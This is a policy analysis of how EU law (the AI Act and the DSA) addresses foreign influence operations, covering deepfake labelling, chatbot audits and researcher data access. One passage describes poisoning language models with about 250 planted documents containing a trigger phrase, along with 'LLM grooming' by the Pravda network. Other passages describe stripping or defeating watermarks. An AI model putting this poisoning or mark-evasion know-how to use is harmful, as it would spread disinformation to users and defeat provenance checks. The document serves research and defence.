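| Labels on deepfakes and some texts | Deployers | 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% |
| High-risk rules for systems meant to influence votes | Providers and deployers | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% |
| Duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model providers | 2 August 2025 (fines possible from August 2026) | €15 million or 3% |

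For large companies, the maximum is whichever of the two figures is higher.

Which authority enforces the Act depends on who broke the rule. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Under the Omnibus, it is also the sole supervisor of providers whose AI systems run on their own company's model, with a few exceptions, and of providers whose systems form part of a very large platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most others, including outside deployers. If a Latvian contractor made an unlabelled deepfake with ChatGPT, Latvia would pursue the contractor, but only the AI Office could pursue OpenAI. Latvia could ask the AI Office to do so, and the office would have up to four months, longer than most election campaigns, to say whether it intended to act.

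### The code on marking AI content

A second voluntary code explains how to comply with the marking and labelling rules. The European Commission (2026) published it on 10 June and, together with the member states' AI Board, later judged it adequate. Providers that follow it use several kinds of mark at once. Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a law firm's summary, mentions digitally signed metadata, a tamper-evident note inside the file that records where the file came from. The code combines this with an invisible watermark, a faint pattern in the image or sound itself.

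About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the European Commission. The providers include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Mistral, as well as Meta, which had rejected the earlier code on general-purpose models. Black Forest Labs, which makes the Flux image models, and the voice-cloning company Resemble.ai also signed. The Commission's list does not include xAI or the image generator Midjourney. The deployers that signed include Lufthansa, Bulgari and the National Bank of Romania, which are unlikely to produce fake election videos.

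The European Commission promises signatories a "legally certain pathway" to showing that they comply. That overstates the benefit a little, since the recitals of the Omnibus state that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption of conformity. Signing mainly makes a provider's methods easier to check. It is too early to tell whether the big generators mark their output reliably, because the deadline for systems already on the market passed only on 2 December 2026.

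### A fake video made abroad

Suppose a contractor in Moscow downloads an open-weight video model, which anyone can copy and run on their own computer. The contractor makes a video in which a German candidate seems to collapse in a hospital corridor, and posts it from 200 fake accounts on X and TikTok.

The model's developer may have no duty to mark the video. Under the guidelines, Article 50 covers AI systems, including open-source ones, but not models or other components released separately. The duty begins when somebody turns the model into a working system, such as an app that takes typed instructions. Even then, a user who controls the software can often remove the marking step. Fernandez and colleagues, who developed a more resistant watermark at Meta in 2023, noted that disabling one line of code was enough to turn off the watermark in Stable Diffusion, an open image model.

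If training took more than 10^25 operations, the developer would also have to assess and reduce systemic risks, even if the model is open. Many open video models probably fall below this threshold. In any case, the developer cannot recall a copy that someone in Moscow has already downloaded.

The contractor is a deployer and must label the video, even from outside the EU. The guidelines cover foreign deployers who foresee that people in the EU will see their output, including those "posting deep fakes on the globally accessible internet". If the contractor built its own system around the model, it may also be a provider and have to mark the video. The law firm Reed Smith points out that the final guidelines narrowed the duties of foreign providers whose output reaches the EU by accident, but this video would hardly reach the EU by accident.

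The contractor's client may have no labelling duty. Under the guidelines, a company is not a deployer if it commissions an advertising agency and does not control how the agency uses AI. By the same logic, the duty would not fall on a foreign ministry that orders "something about the candidate's health" and leaves the rest to the contractor. A military intelligence unit might even argue that the Act does not apply to it, because the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

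The high-risk rules would not help much either, even after December 2027. They apply to systems intended to influence votes, and a general video model is not intended for that. They would cover a special tool the contractor built to sway voters, but a covert operation is unlikely to submit the technical documentation they require.

German voters who repost the video are not deployers, because they did not use the AI. A private supporter who makes a deepfake and posts it does not have to label it either, because the Act exempts purely personal use. The exemption does not apply if the supporter works for a professional campaign. If an organiser's thousands of unpaid volunteers, like those in Romania, used AI to vary the same clip, it would be difficult to decide whether the exemption covered them.

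X and TikTok are not deployers either. The Commission "strongly encourages" platforms to preserve marks and labels, but any obligation to do so comes from the DSA, which lists marking deepfakes as one possible way to reduce a risk. Under recital 136 of the AI Act, the labelling rule should not influence the decision on whether content is illegal, so a missing label alone should not make a video reportable as illegal content.

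So the contractor has broken at least one rule, and a German authority could in theory impose a fine of up to €15 million. It would first have to identify the contractor and then collect the money from Moscow. The EEAS left most of the 2025 incidents it recorded unattributed, and a fine requires much firmer proof than an incident report does.

### What operators actually use

The AI Act has more effect if the operator uses a commercial online service instead. The company that runs the service can mark every output, keep records and close the operator's account, and it usually has staff or assets in the EU that authorities can reach.

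Many operators do use such services. OpenAI's June 2025 report on malicious use describes an operation, probably Russian, that used ChatGPT to write German posts about that year's federal election. The operators ran a Telegram channel and an X account with about 27,000 followers, and a site in the Pravda network republished some of the material. In October 2025 OpenAI described a Russian operation called Stop News that used ChatGPT to write instructions for video generators. The operators apparently made the videos with other companies' tools, so OpenAI could close their accounts but not mark the videos.

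Open models are popular too. CheckFirst and another research group, Reset Tech, studied the Matryoshka network, also known as Operation Overload. They counted 230 pieces of content between July 2023 and June 2024, and 587 between September 2024 and May 2025. They linked the increase to consumer AI tools and traced some images to Flux, a model developed by Black Forest Labs. The company has now signed the marking code, but it also publishes versions of Flux that people can run themselves, and it has little control over whether the marks remain on images made with those versions.

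AI seems to help operators mostly by making production cheaper. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) studied DCWeekly, a site with Russian links that posed as an American news outlet. After the site began rewriting articles with OpenAI's models in September 2023, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as earlier ones. This is good evidence that AI allowed a small team to produce more without losing quality, but it does not show that more people read the site.

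OpenAI similarly found in October 2025 that operators were using AI to speed up old methods and were not gaining new abilities from its models. That fits the EEAS's finding that much of the AI-generated material was of low quality. However, the EEAS's count of incidents involving AI and OpenAI's case studies probably both understate the use of AI. OpenAI sees only its own customers, and outside investigators often cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote a short post.

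### Do marks survive, and do platforms show them?

Signed metadata is hard to forge but easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't preserve it, and a platform may delete it when compressing an upload. A watermark is part of the image, so it survives ordinary copying better, but a determined attacker can often damage it. In 2025, Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, an attack that works without knowledge of the watermark or access to its detector. It cut the detection rate for the most resistant image watermark they tested to 43%. The attack takes some computing power and skill, which a well-funded contractor could easily buy.

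Companies can make detection more reliable by sharing tools. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, lists OpenAI, Nvidia and the voice company ElevenLabs among Google's partners in this effort. Under the guidelines, providers should also use common industry standards where they exist. Without shared tools or standards, a journalist with a suspicious clip might have to try 30 separate detectors. Even if all of them came back negative, the clip could still have come from an open model that doesn't mark its output.

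A mark is also useless to most viewers unless the platform displays it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with signed metadata to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the video's origin, and viewers had to open the description to see it. The same month Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported that Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube had correctly labelled only about 30% of 516 test posts of AI-generated material. The test used openly available AI tools and made little effort to hide that the material was AI-generated.

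Both tests took place before Article 50 applied. Detection may have improved since, because more generators now mark their output. But the platforms' role has changed less, because the AI Act still does not require them to read or display the marks.

Labels may therefore be most useful for narrowing down what investigators need to check. Suppose 1,000 AI videos about an election are online. Parties, media and comedians made 950 of them and labelled 90% of those, while a covert operation made the other 50 and labelled none. About a third of the 145 unlabelled videos then come from the operation, compared with one in 20 of all the videos. But viewers who grow used to seeing labels on AI videos may take the 50 unlabelled fakes for real footage.

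### How a state claim reaches a chatbot's answer

The Pravda network consists of news sites in many languages and has no connection with the Russian newspaper of that name. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and counted 193 sites. The sites automatically republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels, and do almost no reporting of their own.

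The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated in early 2025 that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people read them. NewsGuard cites an estimate of 955 monthly visitors for the network's main English-language site. The American Sunlight Project therefore suggested that the articles might be meant for machines, and called the practice "LLM grooming", after the large language models that power chatbots.

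The claim could reach a chatbot's answers in several ways. A developer may collect the articles from the web as training data, so that the model learns the claim. A chatbot that searches the web may find an article while answering a question and summarise it. The claim may also first pass through a more respectable source such as Wikipedia, which AI developers rely on heavily. CheckFirst and DFRLab found almost 2,000 links to Pravda sites on Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

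Training is the most worrying route because a developer cannot easily remove a claim from a finished model. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute showed that about 250 planted documents could train models of very different sizes to produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. This weakens the assumption that a few thousand propaganda articles would have no effect among billions of honest ones. But the phrase appeared nowhere else in the training data, while a model learns about the war in Ukraine from many sources. The experiment is therefore most relevant to obscure claims that nobody else has written about.

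Search is easier to manipulate and also easier to fix. Someone might ask a chatbot whether Ukraine's president has banned a particular American app. If the only pages on the subject are 40 copies of one Pravda article, a search returns 40 results that seem to confirm the claim. Researchers call this lack of reliable information a data void. A single good fact-check can partly fill it, and the chatbot's provider can exclude the Pravda sites from the search results within a day.

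### What the audits found

NewsGuard published the best-known audit in March 2025. It put each of 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network to 10 leading chatbots in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. The chatbots repeated the claim in about 33% of the 450 answers, rebutted it in 48% and gave no useful answer in the rest.

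Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a very different conclusion later that year in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (*Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*). They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often to warn about them. The references appeared mostly on subjects about which mainstream media had published little, so the researchers blamed data voids rather than successful grooming.

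In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek with 300 queries in five languages about the war in Ukraine.

| Audit | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims in 3 phrasings, 10 chatbots, 450 answers | 33% repeated the claim; 12% linked to Pravda articles |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 questions, 4 chatbots | 5% repeated disinformation; 8% referred to Pravda sites |
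| ISD | 300 queries in 5 languages, 4 chatbots | 18% cited sources linked to the Russian state |

The first two audits differ much less on how often chatbots refer to Pravda than on how often they repeat its claims. In NewsGuard's audit, about 151 answers repeated a false claim and 56 answers linked to Pravda articles, so at least 95 or so repeated a claim without linking to the network. Some chatbots may have learned the claims in training or found them on other sites. Others may have done what the user asked, since NewsGuard posed as a propagandist in a third of the prompts.

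ISD's results depend on how the questions were phrased. Chatbots cited sources linked to the Russian state in 11% of answers to neutral questions, 18% for slanted questions and 24% for malicious ones. An average of all three helps estimate how easily a propagandist can misuse a chatbot, but it exaggerates what an ordinary user will see. ISD also counted citations, which can be appropriate, such as when a chatbot cites a Russian ministry to answer a question about Russia's position.

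Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not disclosing its prompts, so others cannot repeat its test. NewsGuard also sells data on false claims to AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem. But Alyukov and colleagues' own sample of 13 questions is small. If most of them concern well-reported subjects, the rate will be low, and three or four more questions about obscure rumours could easily double it. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often chatbots mislead Europeans, because neither group chose its questions at random from those people ask.

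The data-void explanation is more convincing for most of these errors, and another NewsGuard series supports it. Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of answers repeating false claims about the news rose from 18% to 35%, while refusals fell from 31% to zero. Over that year, chatbots increasingly searched the web and answered questions about current events that they had previously declined. Not all of the claims were Russian, but the change suggests that such errors depend heavily on how readily a chatbot answers from poor sources.

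The Pravda network can still do harm by filling data voids. It publishes 3.6 million articles a year in dozens of languages, so it will fill many of them, whether or not its owners planned to influence chatbots. The voids are probably largest in languages with few newsrooms. All of these audits tested models that the companies have since replaced, so their figures are more useful for explaining the problem than for measuring it at the end of 2026.

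### Which AI Act duties cover a false answer?

If a chatbot repeats a Pravda claim as fact in response to an innocent question, its provider has probably not broken the AI Act. The user already knows that the answer comes from AI, and a machine-readable mark would confirm this without showing whether the answer is true. The chatbot was not intended to influence votes, and its provider did not set out to deceive anyone.

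The AI Act's duties on systemic risk come closest to covering chatbots that repeat disinformation. But the code defines harmful manipulation as involving strategic attempts to change beliefs, and a chatbot that repeats claims from an unreliable website has no strategy. Hacker and colleagues count large-scale "hallucinations", or false statements generated by a model, among the systemic risks that current definitions overlook. They also see combining an AI model with a large platform as a separate source of risk, since the platform can spread the model's mistakes. In their view, the DSA identifies systemic risks better than the newer AI Act.

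### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The DSA became much more relevant to chatbots on 31 August 2026, when the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. The Commission lists 159.1 million monthly EU users for the service. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) reports 120.4 million for the search feature in the six months to September 2025, so its audience grew by about a third in roughly a year.

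OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the stricter duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce the risks its service creates, including those to elections and public security. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, add that the company must pay for independent audits, give researchers access to data and publish an archive of the advertisements it has begun to show in Europe.

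For the Pravda network, this means that OpenAI will have to examine whether outsiders can manipulate the sources ChatGPT uses. To do this seriously, OpenAI might ask ChatGPT the same 500 questions in all 24 official EU languages and compare the answers. If ChatGPT repeated false claims in 2% of its English answers but 15% of its Estonian ones, OpenAI would have to consider a remedy, though the DSA would not require every answer to be correct. OpenAI could rank the copied sites lower, count 40 identical articles as one source, or have ChatGPT say that it has found no reliable reporting.

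It is less clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service" because it can answer either by searching the web or from what the model learned in training. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it searches the web for 46% of queries, and the system usually triggers a search automatically. Two people could ask the same question and receive the same false claim, one from a Pravda page and the other from the model's training. It would be odd if OpenAI had to assess the risk of only the answer from the Pravda page.

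Lorente and Gardhouse argue that a chatbot answering from its training is also doing a kind of search, since people use both for the same purpose. That stretches the legal definition, which refers to searches of "in principle, all websites". Vermeulen and Lemoine argue more simply that the chat function could be one of the service's "related systems", whose risks Article 34 covers. This seems the better basis, because the same model writes the answers with or without search, and OpenAI can hardly assess the search function without examining that model.

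Google Search and Bing faced these duties for AI answers before OpenAI did. The European Commission designated both as very large search engines in April 2023, and both now write AI summaries. In March 2024 the Commission asked both about the risks of generative AI, including false answers that could mislead voters, and it sent Bing a further request that May. The Commission's list shows no formal proceedings against either by November 2026. The investigation of Grok on X is the only open DSA case that focuses on a chatbot, and it began over sexualised images.

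### Where the two laws overlap

ChatGPT now falls under both laws, as do AI features that Google, Meta or X build into their designated services. To avoid duplicate work, the Omnibus makes the DSA's risk assessment, countermeasures and audit the "first point of entry" for checking such systems. Recital 118 of the AI Act goes further for the underlying models. If a model is part of a very large platform or search engine and the DSA already covers the risks, its provider is presumed to have met the AI Act's corresponding duties.

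This saves companies from writing two reports about the same chatbot, but it could leave some risks unexamined. For example, OpenAI might examine ChatGPT's search results in its DSA report and persuasive conversations in its AI Act report, but not what happens when a persuasive model relies on planted sources. The presumption ends if significant risks emerge that the DSA does not cover, but only once someone has identified them.

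The Commission enforces both laws against these companies, but according to the Omnibus recitals, its officials may use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. Suppose OpenAI gave the AI Office test results showing that a model often repeats Russian claims in Lithuanian. The DSA team could ask the AI Office for its opinion on a risk assessment, but it would need OpenAI's consent or a new request under the DSA to use the results. This would slow a case down but not necessarily stop it.

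The Commission can fine a company under both laws, as long as it respects the rule against punishing the same conduct twice and the total is proportionate. The DSA's maximum fine of 6% of turnover is twice the AI Act's maximum for most breaches, so the Commission would have good reason to treat a chatbot's effect on elections as a DSA case.

However, it can do so only for designated services. Claude, DeepSeek, Perplexity and Mistral's Le Chat were not on the Commission's list in November 2026. If any of them repeated the same Pravda article as ChatGPT, its provider would have no duty under Article 34 to find out why.

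## Can anyone outside the platforms check what is happening on them?

Outsiders can check some of what happens on the largest platforms, but so far not what matters most for influence operations. They can collect public posts if the platform cooperates, and they can look up who paid for an advertisement. Only the platforms know which accounts share a phone, or how many people saw a network's posts before the platform removed them. Article 40 of the DSA lets researchers request such internal records, but by mid-September 2026 the authorities had not approved any requests.

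### Access to public data

Article 40(12) covers data that is already public, such as posts and their like counts. Coimisiún na Meán's *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a guide from Ireland's Digital Services Coordinator, explains that researchers apply to the platform itself. They might ask for access to an API, which lets software request thousands of posts at once. Both universities and non-profit groups qualify, but applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and keep the data secure. The platform must give access without undue delay, though the Act sets no deadline in days.

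In December 2024 the fact-checking organisation Science Feedback asked six platforms for a random sample of 200,000 public posts per language. According to its *Second Measurement of the State of Online Disinformation in Europe* (2026), only LinkedIn supplied it. TikTok and YouTube gave access to their APIs, which can search by keyword or date but cannot produce a random sample. X refused after three weeks, saying the project did not meet the requirements of Article 34 of the DSA, although the project covered politics and public health. Science Feedback appealed, and thirteen months later X had not replied.

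A random sample is valuable because a keyword search finds only what researchers already know to look for. If they search for "election fraud", they will miss a network spreading a new story about a candidate's health.

The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, reports inconsistent application forms, stalled requests and poor data quality in the first year. The Commission asked 17 platforms how they were complying, according to the think tank interface. It fined X partly because of obstacles to data access.

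### Election data in court

Researchers can also sue for access to data. Before Germany's election in February 2025, Democracy Reporting International asked X for public data such as the reach of posts and how often they were shared. X refused, and on 4 February the organisation sued with the help of GFF, a German civil rights group. Within days a Berlin court told X to provide the data until shortly after the vote, according to heise online's *X must grant researchers access to data on the Bundestag election*.

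X never had to hand over the data. After a hearing in May, the court lifted its order because the case was not urgent enough, according to heise online's *Data access for researchers*. But the judges accepted that the organisation could rely on the DSA. According to GFF's *Strengthening Research Access to Platform Data Across the EU* (2025), they also held that German courts could hear such claims, so researchers in Germany don't have to sue X in Ireland.

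The second attempt led the Berlin Court of Appeal to order X, on 17 February 2026, to provide public data for research on Hungary's election of 12 April. The order took effect immediately, 54 days before the vote. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) report in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that it covered API access without quotas until 30 June. Democracy Reporting International wanted to study foreign interference and bot networks, according to *Data access under the DSA* by Hausfeld, the law firm that represented the organisation.

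The ruling helps researchers, but the organisation needed a law firm and a specialist civil rights group to get it. A small group in Malta would struggle to do the same before an election there. The order also covers only public data. Researchers could use this data to find that 300 accounts had posted the same sentence within ten minutes, but not that 290 of them had logged in from one phone.

### An application for internal data

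Article 40(4) covers the internal records, including users' recommendation histories and company documents. Only "vetted researchers", who must belong to a research organisation, can obtain them. The coordinator of the country where the platform has its EU base decides who qualifies. For most big social networks, that is the Irish coordinator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 services designated at the time (Coimisiún na Meán (2025)).

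The procedure for requesting data comes from a delegated act, a set of detailed rules that the European Commission adopted in 2025. Researchers first have to work out what to request. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a record of a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, describes the catalogues as superficial. A researcher who wants to know which accounts share a device may therefore have to guess whether TikTok keeps that data.

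The researchers then apply through an online portal, separately for each platform. They must explain why they need the data, how they will protect it and what they will publish. They can send the application to their own country's coordinator for a first opinion or directly to the coordinator that decides. The deciding coordinator has about 80 working days, or nearly four months, to reach a decision.

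If the coordinator approves the researchers' application, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" for the data. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, either because it does not have the data or because access would seriously endanger its security or trade secrets. If it asks for changes, it must propose an alternative, and the coordinator has another 15 days to respond. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, by the Irish law firm Matheson, lists mediation and a data access agreement among the later steps. A platform that thinks the researchers are entitled to no data may also appeal under Irish law. Even a smooth application could therefore take longer than an election campaign.

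Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their own application for TikTok data in *If at first you don't succeed*. Their team of two computer scientists and a lawyer wanted to study how hidden payments to influencers had helped candidates on TikTok in Romania's 2024 election. They asked for posts that TikTok's API had failed to deliver, and for internal data on reshares, reported content and moderation rules. They applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the Irish coordinator rejected the application on 19 February 2026.

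The application failed five of seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not justified the data and time periods well enough or shown that its security was adequate. It had also not proved that its members were university researchers, because the documents were not in a language the Irish coordinator accepts. Goanta and Iamnitchi largely blame themselves, and conclude that an application is a legal procedure that needs a university's lawyers and security staff from the start. But two of the team had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure, and the Irish guidance came out after they had applied. If they misjudged what the coordinator wanted, most other researchers probably would too.

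The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that coordinators had received 49 of researchers' applications for data access by 19 May 2026, with main subjects including illegal content, advertising transparency and AI features. According to Bruns's notes of 16 September, coordinators had still approved none, more than ten months after the portal opened.

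There are good reasons for strict checks. Records of who watched which political video can reveal people's opinions, and in the Cambridge Analytica scandal a researcher passed Facebook users' data to a political consultancy. But a coordinator could reduce that risk by letting researchers analyse data on a secure computer that prevents copying. So far the strict checks have protected users' privacy, but they have also kept researchers from learning anything about any election from internal data.

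### How to trace an operation through its advertisements

Anyone can search an advertising archive without permission. Article 39 of the Digital Services Act requires the archive to show each advertisement, its subject, who paid for it, how it was targeted, when it ran and how many people it reached in each member state. The platform has to keep the entry for a year after the advertisement last ran.

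Suppose a voter sends a journalist a screenshot of an advertisement about a candidate's secret illness. The journalist looks it up in the platform's advertisement archive and finds that a company in Cyprus paid for it. A search for that company turns up 60 more advertisements on 12 pages, in German, French and Polish, all linking to websites registered in the same week. According to the archive, 400,000 people saw the German ones, which started the day after the candidate's nomination. The journalist can now look for the company in Cyprus's business register and in other platforms' archives. Fact-checkers do use advertisements this way. EFCSN reports that its member Demagog traced a coordinated operation against Moldovan voters abroad through Facebook advertisements.

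A careful contractor would use a different company for each page, leaving the links as the best evidence, so it matters whether an archive includes them. In May 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's archive gave too little information about what advertisements contained, whom they targeted and who had paid for them, and that users could not search it properly.

TikTok's binding commitments of December 2025 address most of these problems. TikTok must show complete advertisements, including their links, within 24 hours and disclose the targeting criteria that advertisers chose. It must also break down the audience by age group, gender and member state, and provide better search filters. Outsiders can test some of this, for instance by buying a harmless advertisement and checking whether it appears with the right link the next day.

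The Digital Services Act itself limits what the advertising archive can show, and no commitment by a platform changes this. If a platform removes an advertisement because it is illegal or breaks the platform's rules, Article 39(3) requires the archive to leave out its content, the advertiser and the payer. The entry then gives only the reason for the removal and data such as dates and reach. This prevents the archive from republishing fraudulent or defamatory material, but it also hides the advertisements an investigator would most want to compare. The journalist in the example should therefore save copies before reporting the network to the platform.

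### How much misinformation do people see?

Science Feedback and its partners compared Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, TikTok, X and YouTube in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain, first in March and April 2025 and again in October. In the second round, they collected about 3.3 million posts with 18 billion views.

To find the posts, fact-checkers chose about 100 search terms per language on five subjects: the war in Ukraine, climate change, health, migration and national politics. Half were neutral, such as "Zelensky", and the rest were ambiguous or typical of misinformation, such as "climate scam". A language model then filtered out irrelevant material, such as celebrity gossip.

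From what remained, the project drew a random sample of 500 posts for each platform in each country, with each post's chance of selection in proportion to its views. A fact-checker assessed every post in the sample. A second fact-checker independently assessed a fifth of them, and the two agreed on 85% of those.

The project counts a post as "mis/disinformation" if it states or clearly implies a verifiably false or misleading claim that may cause public harm. It divides the number of such posts by the total of false, credible and unverifiable posts. Opinions usually count as unverifiable.

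| Platform | False or misleading posts, October 2025 (95% confidence interval) | Change since spring 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TikTok | 25.0% (22.6–27.5%) | Up from about 20% |
| Facebook | 14.9% (13.2–16.8%) | No significant change |
| YouTube | 12.3% (10.6–13.9%) | Up from about 8.5% |
| X | 10.6% (9.0–12.2%) | No significant change |
| Instagram | 7.7% (6.5–9.2%) | No significant change |
| LinkedIn | 1.0% (0.5–1.5%) | No significant change |

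TikTok's figure applies to posts on five contentious subjects, so it does not mean that a quarter of everything on TikTok is false. The choice of search terms probably raised the figure, because fact-checkers dropped an ambiguous or misinformation-related term if its first 20 results contained no viral misinformation. The figure is also an average across countries that differed widely, with a share of about 39% in France but 17% in Spain.

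The comparison between platforms is more reliable than the absolute figures, because the project used the same terms everywhere. The changes over time are harder to interpret, because TikTok and YouTube, the only platforms where the share rose significantly, are also the two that gave the project API access for the second round. Some of the increase may therefore come from the new way of collecting posts.

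The second round also covered AI-generated images and video, which appeared in 24% of the false posts on TikTok and 19% on YouTube. Across all platforms, only 16.5% of such posts carried a visible label, though the AI Act's labelling duties did not yet apply.

### The gap between low- and high-credibility accounts

Science Feedback also compared accounts that repeatedly share false claims with reliable ones, such as established news organisations. EFCSN reports that low-credibility accounts receive around 8 times more interactions on YouTube and 7 times more on Facebook. It omits that Science Feedback measured interactions per post per 1,000 followers, which matters because the reliable accounts have far more followers.

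In October 2025, low-credibility accounts on YouTube received about 8 interactions per post per 1,000 followers, about 11 times the 0.7 for reliable accounts. But reliable accounts had 1.5 million followers on average, while low-credibility accounts had 440,000. Multiplying these averages suggests that a low-credibility account received roughly 3,500 interactions per post, about three times the 1,100 for a reliable one. The same rough calculation for Facebook gives less than twice as many.

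Small accounts also tend to get more interactions per follower, whatever they post. Science Feedback therefore divided the accounts into four groups by number of followers and compared the two types within each group. The last column below shows the smallest and largest gaps between the two types across those groups, calculated from Science Feedback's figures.

| Platform | Gap, spring 2025 | Gap, October 2025 | Gap among accounts of similar size, October 2025 |
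| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube | About 8.5 times | About 11 times | 2.4 to 6.6 times |
| Facebook | About 7 times | About 9 times | 4.2 to 8.1 times |
| X | About 4 times | About 10 times | 2.8 to 28.5 times |

Science Feedback concludes that its results are generally unchanged when it compares accounts of similar size. The direction of the results is generally the same, but the gap shrinks considerably on YouTube. On TikTok, where the overall gap is about twofold, it disappears in three of the four size groups.

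Science Feedback attributes the gap to the platforms' algorithms, which may well contribute. But an outrageous claim would probably attract more comments even in a feed that showed the newest posts first, and some of those comments may come from people pointing out that the claim is false. If a foreign contractor bought 5,000 likes for a post, those likes would also count as interactions.

### Why this does not measure foreign operations

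Health accounted for 43% of the false posts that Science Feedback found, and the war in Ukraine for 23%. The most common story was that diet or folk remedies can cure serious diseases. The total counts a false post the same way whether it comes from someone who sincerely believes it or from a Russian contractor. Science Feedback acknowledges that nobody can establish intent from a single post, and its method does not try to identify who is behind an account.

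It also misses much of what foreign operations do. A fake account that shares a true story to divide voters is not spreading misinformation. On Facebook, the project could download posts only from pages with at least 15,000 followers or likes and from verified profiles with at least 25,000 followers. A network of 5,000 fake accounts with 40 followers each would not enter the sample, even if it helped a larger page's post spread.

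A successful removal might not show up in the figures. Suppose a foreign operation produced one in 20 of the false posts in TikTok's sample, and TikTok deleted all of them. The share of false posts would fall from 25% to about 24%, well within the margin of error. A new health craze could also raise the share while foreign operations were shrinking.

To measure foreign operations, researchers would need three kinds of internal data:

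- **Removed accounts:** their posts, the dates when they opened and closed, and the reason for removal. Twitter published archives of this kind for state-backed operations from 2018, so it is feasible.
- **Linked identifiers:** codes showing which accounts shared a device, an internet address or a means of payment. A platform could replace the real details with random numbers, so that researchers could see that two accounts belonged together without learning who owned them.
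- **Exposure by country:** how many different people saw the material in each member state before its removal, not counting the operation's own accounts.

Researchers with a list of removed accounts could also estimate how many the platform had missed. Suppose TikTok has removed 4,000 accounts from a network, and outside investigators have independently found 300. If 240 of those 300 are on TikTok's list, researchers would estimate that TikTok had caught about 80% of the network, and that the whole network had about 5,000 accounts. The 80% is probably too high, because clumsy accounts are easier for both TikTok and outside investigators to find. But it is a much better basis for judging detection than the 4,000 removals alone.

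Exposure data would show how many real people the network had reached, and linked identifiers would help separate those people from the operation's own machines. The identifiers could also connect accounts with others whose operators investigators already know, but they would not prove that a foreign government was responsible, since a contractor can rent servers in any country.

Vetted researchers could request all of this under Article 40(4). The platforms' annual auditors already have access to internal data, but they have not used it very well. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. The study covered rules on recommender systems, minors and advertising, but not election risks. It recommends that auditors simulate users and observe how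 the algorithms respond. To test a platform's defences against influence operations, an auditor could, with the platform's permission, run 200 harmless fake accounts that all promote the same cooking video, and record how many accounts the platform catches and whether their likes bring the video to real users.

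## Have foreign influence operations shrunk since the rules took effect?

Foreign influence operations have probably not shrunk overall. Researchers in Europe have followed three Russian operations especially closely. Doppelganger, which clones newspaper websites and has promoted them with advertisements, has shrunk on the platform where it bought most of its audience. The other two have grown. Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka, makes fake news reports and sends them to fact-checkers, and Storm-1516 stages videos and plants them on false news sites. Only Doppelganger was well under way when the DSA's strictest duties began in August 2023, so only it allows even a rough before-and-after comparison.

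### Doppelganger

Doppelganger's operators publish slanted or invented articles on their imitations of newspaper websites. They use bots to spread the links on X, and they bought advertisements on Facebook through throwaway pages. The advertisements were probably more useful to the operators than the bots, because Meta showed them to real people in the country the operators had chosen.

EU DisinfoLab exposed the operation in September 2022, and that December Meta attributed it to two Russian companies, Structura and the Social Design Agency. The EU sanctioned both in July 2023. In 2024 an anonymous source passed thousands of the agency's files to journalists at Delfi Estonia and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, which makes this one of the best-documented attributions of an influence operation.

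In *Influence by Design*, Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova (2025) used these files to connect the agency to specific advertisements. They compared 452 of its cartoons with images from 6,220 advertisements, using software that recognises a picture even after small changes, and matched 76 cartoons to 360 advertisements. For example, on 14 November 2023 the agency drew a Ukrainian soldier next to an arm with an American flag on its sleeve. The same day, Meta started showing 12 advertisements with altered versions of the drawing, in which a German flag replaced the American one. It is hard to see who outside the agency could have had the drawing so soon.

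More recently, Lyndell (2026), in *Putin’s “Doppelgängers”*, named Foreign Ministry officials and staff of Russia's Security Council among the people behind the European campaign.

### How many advertisements did Meta catch?

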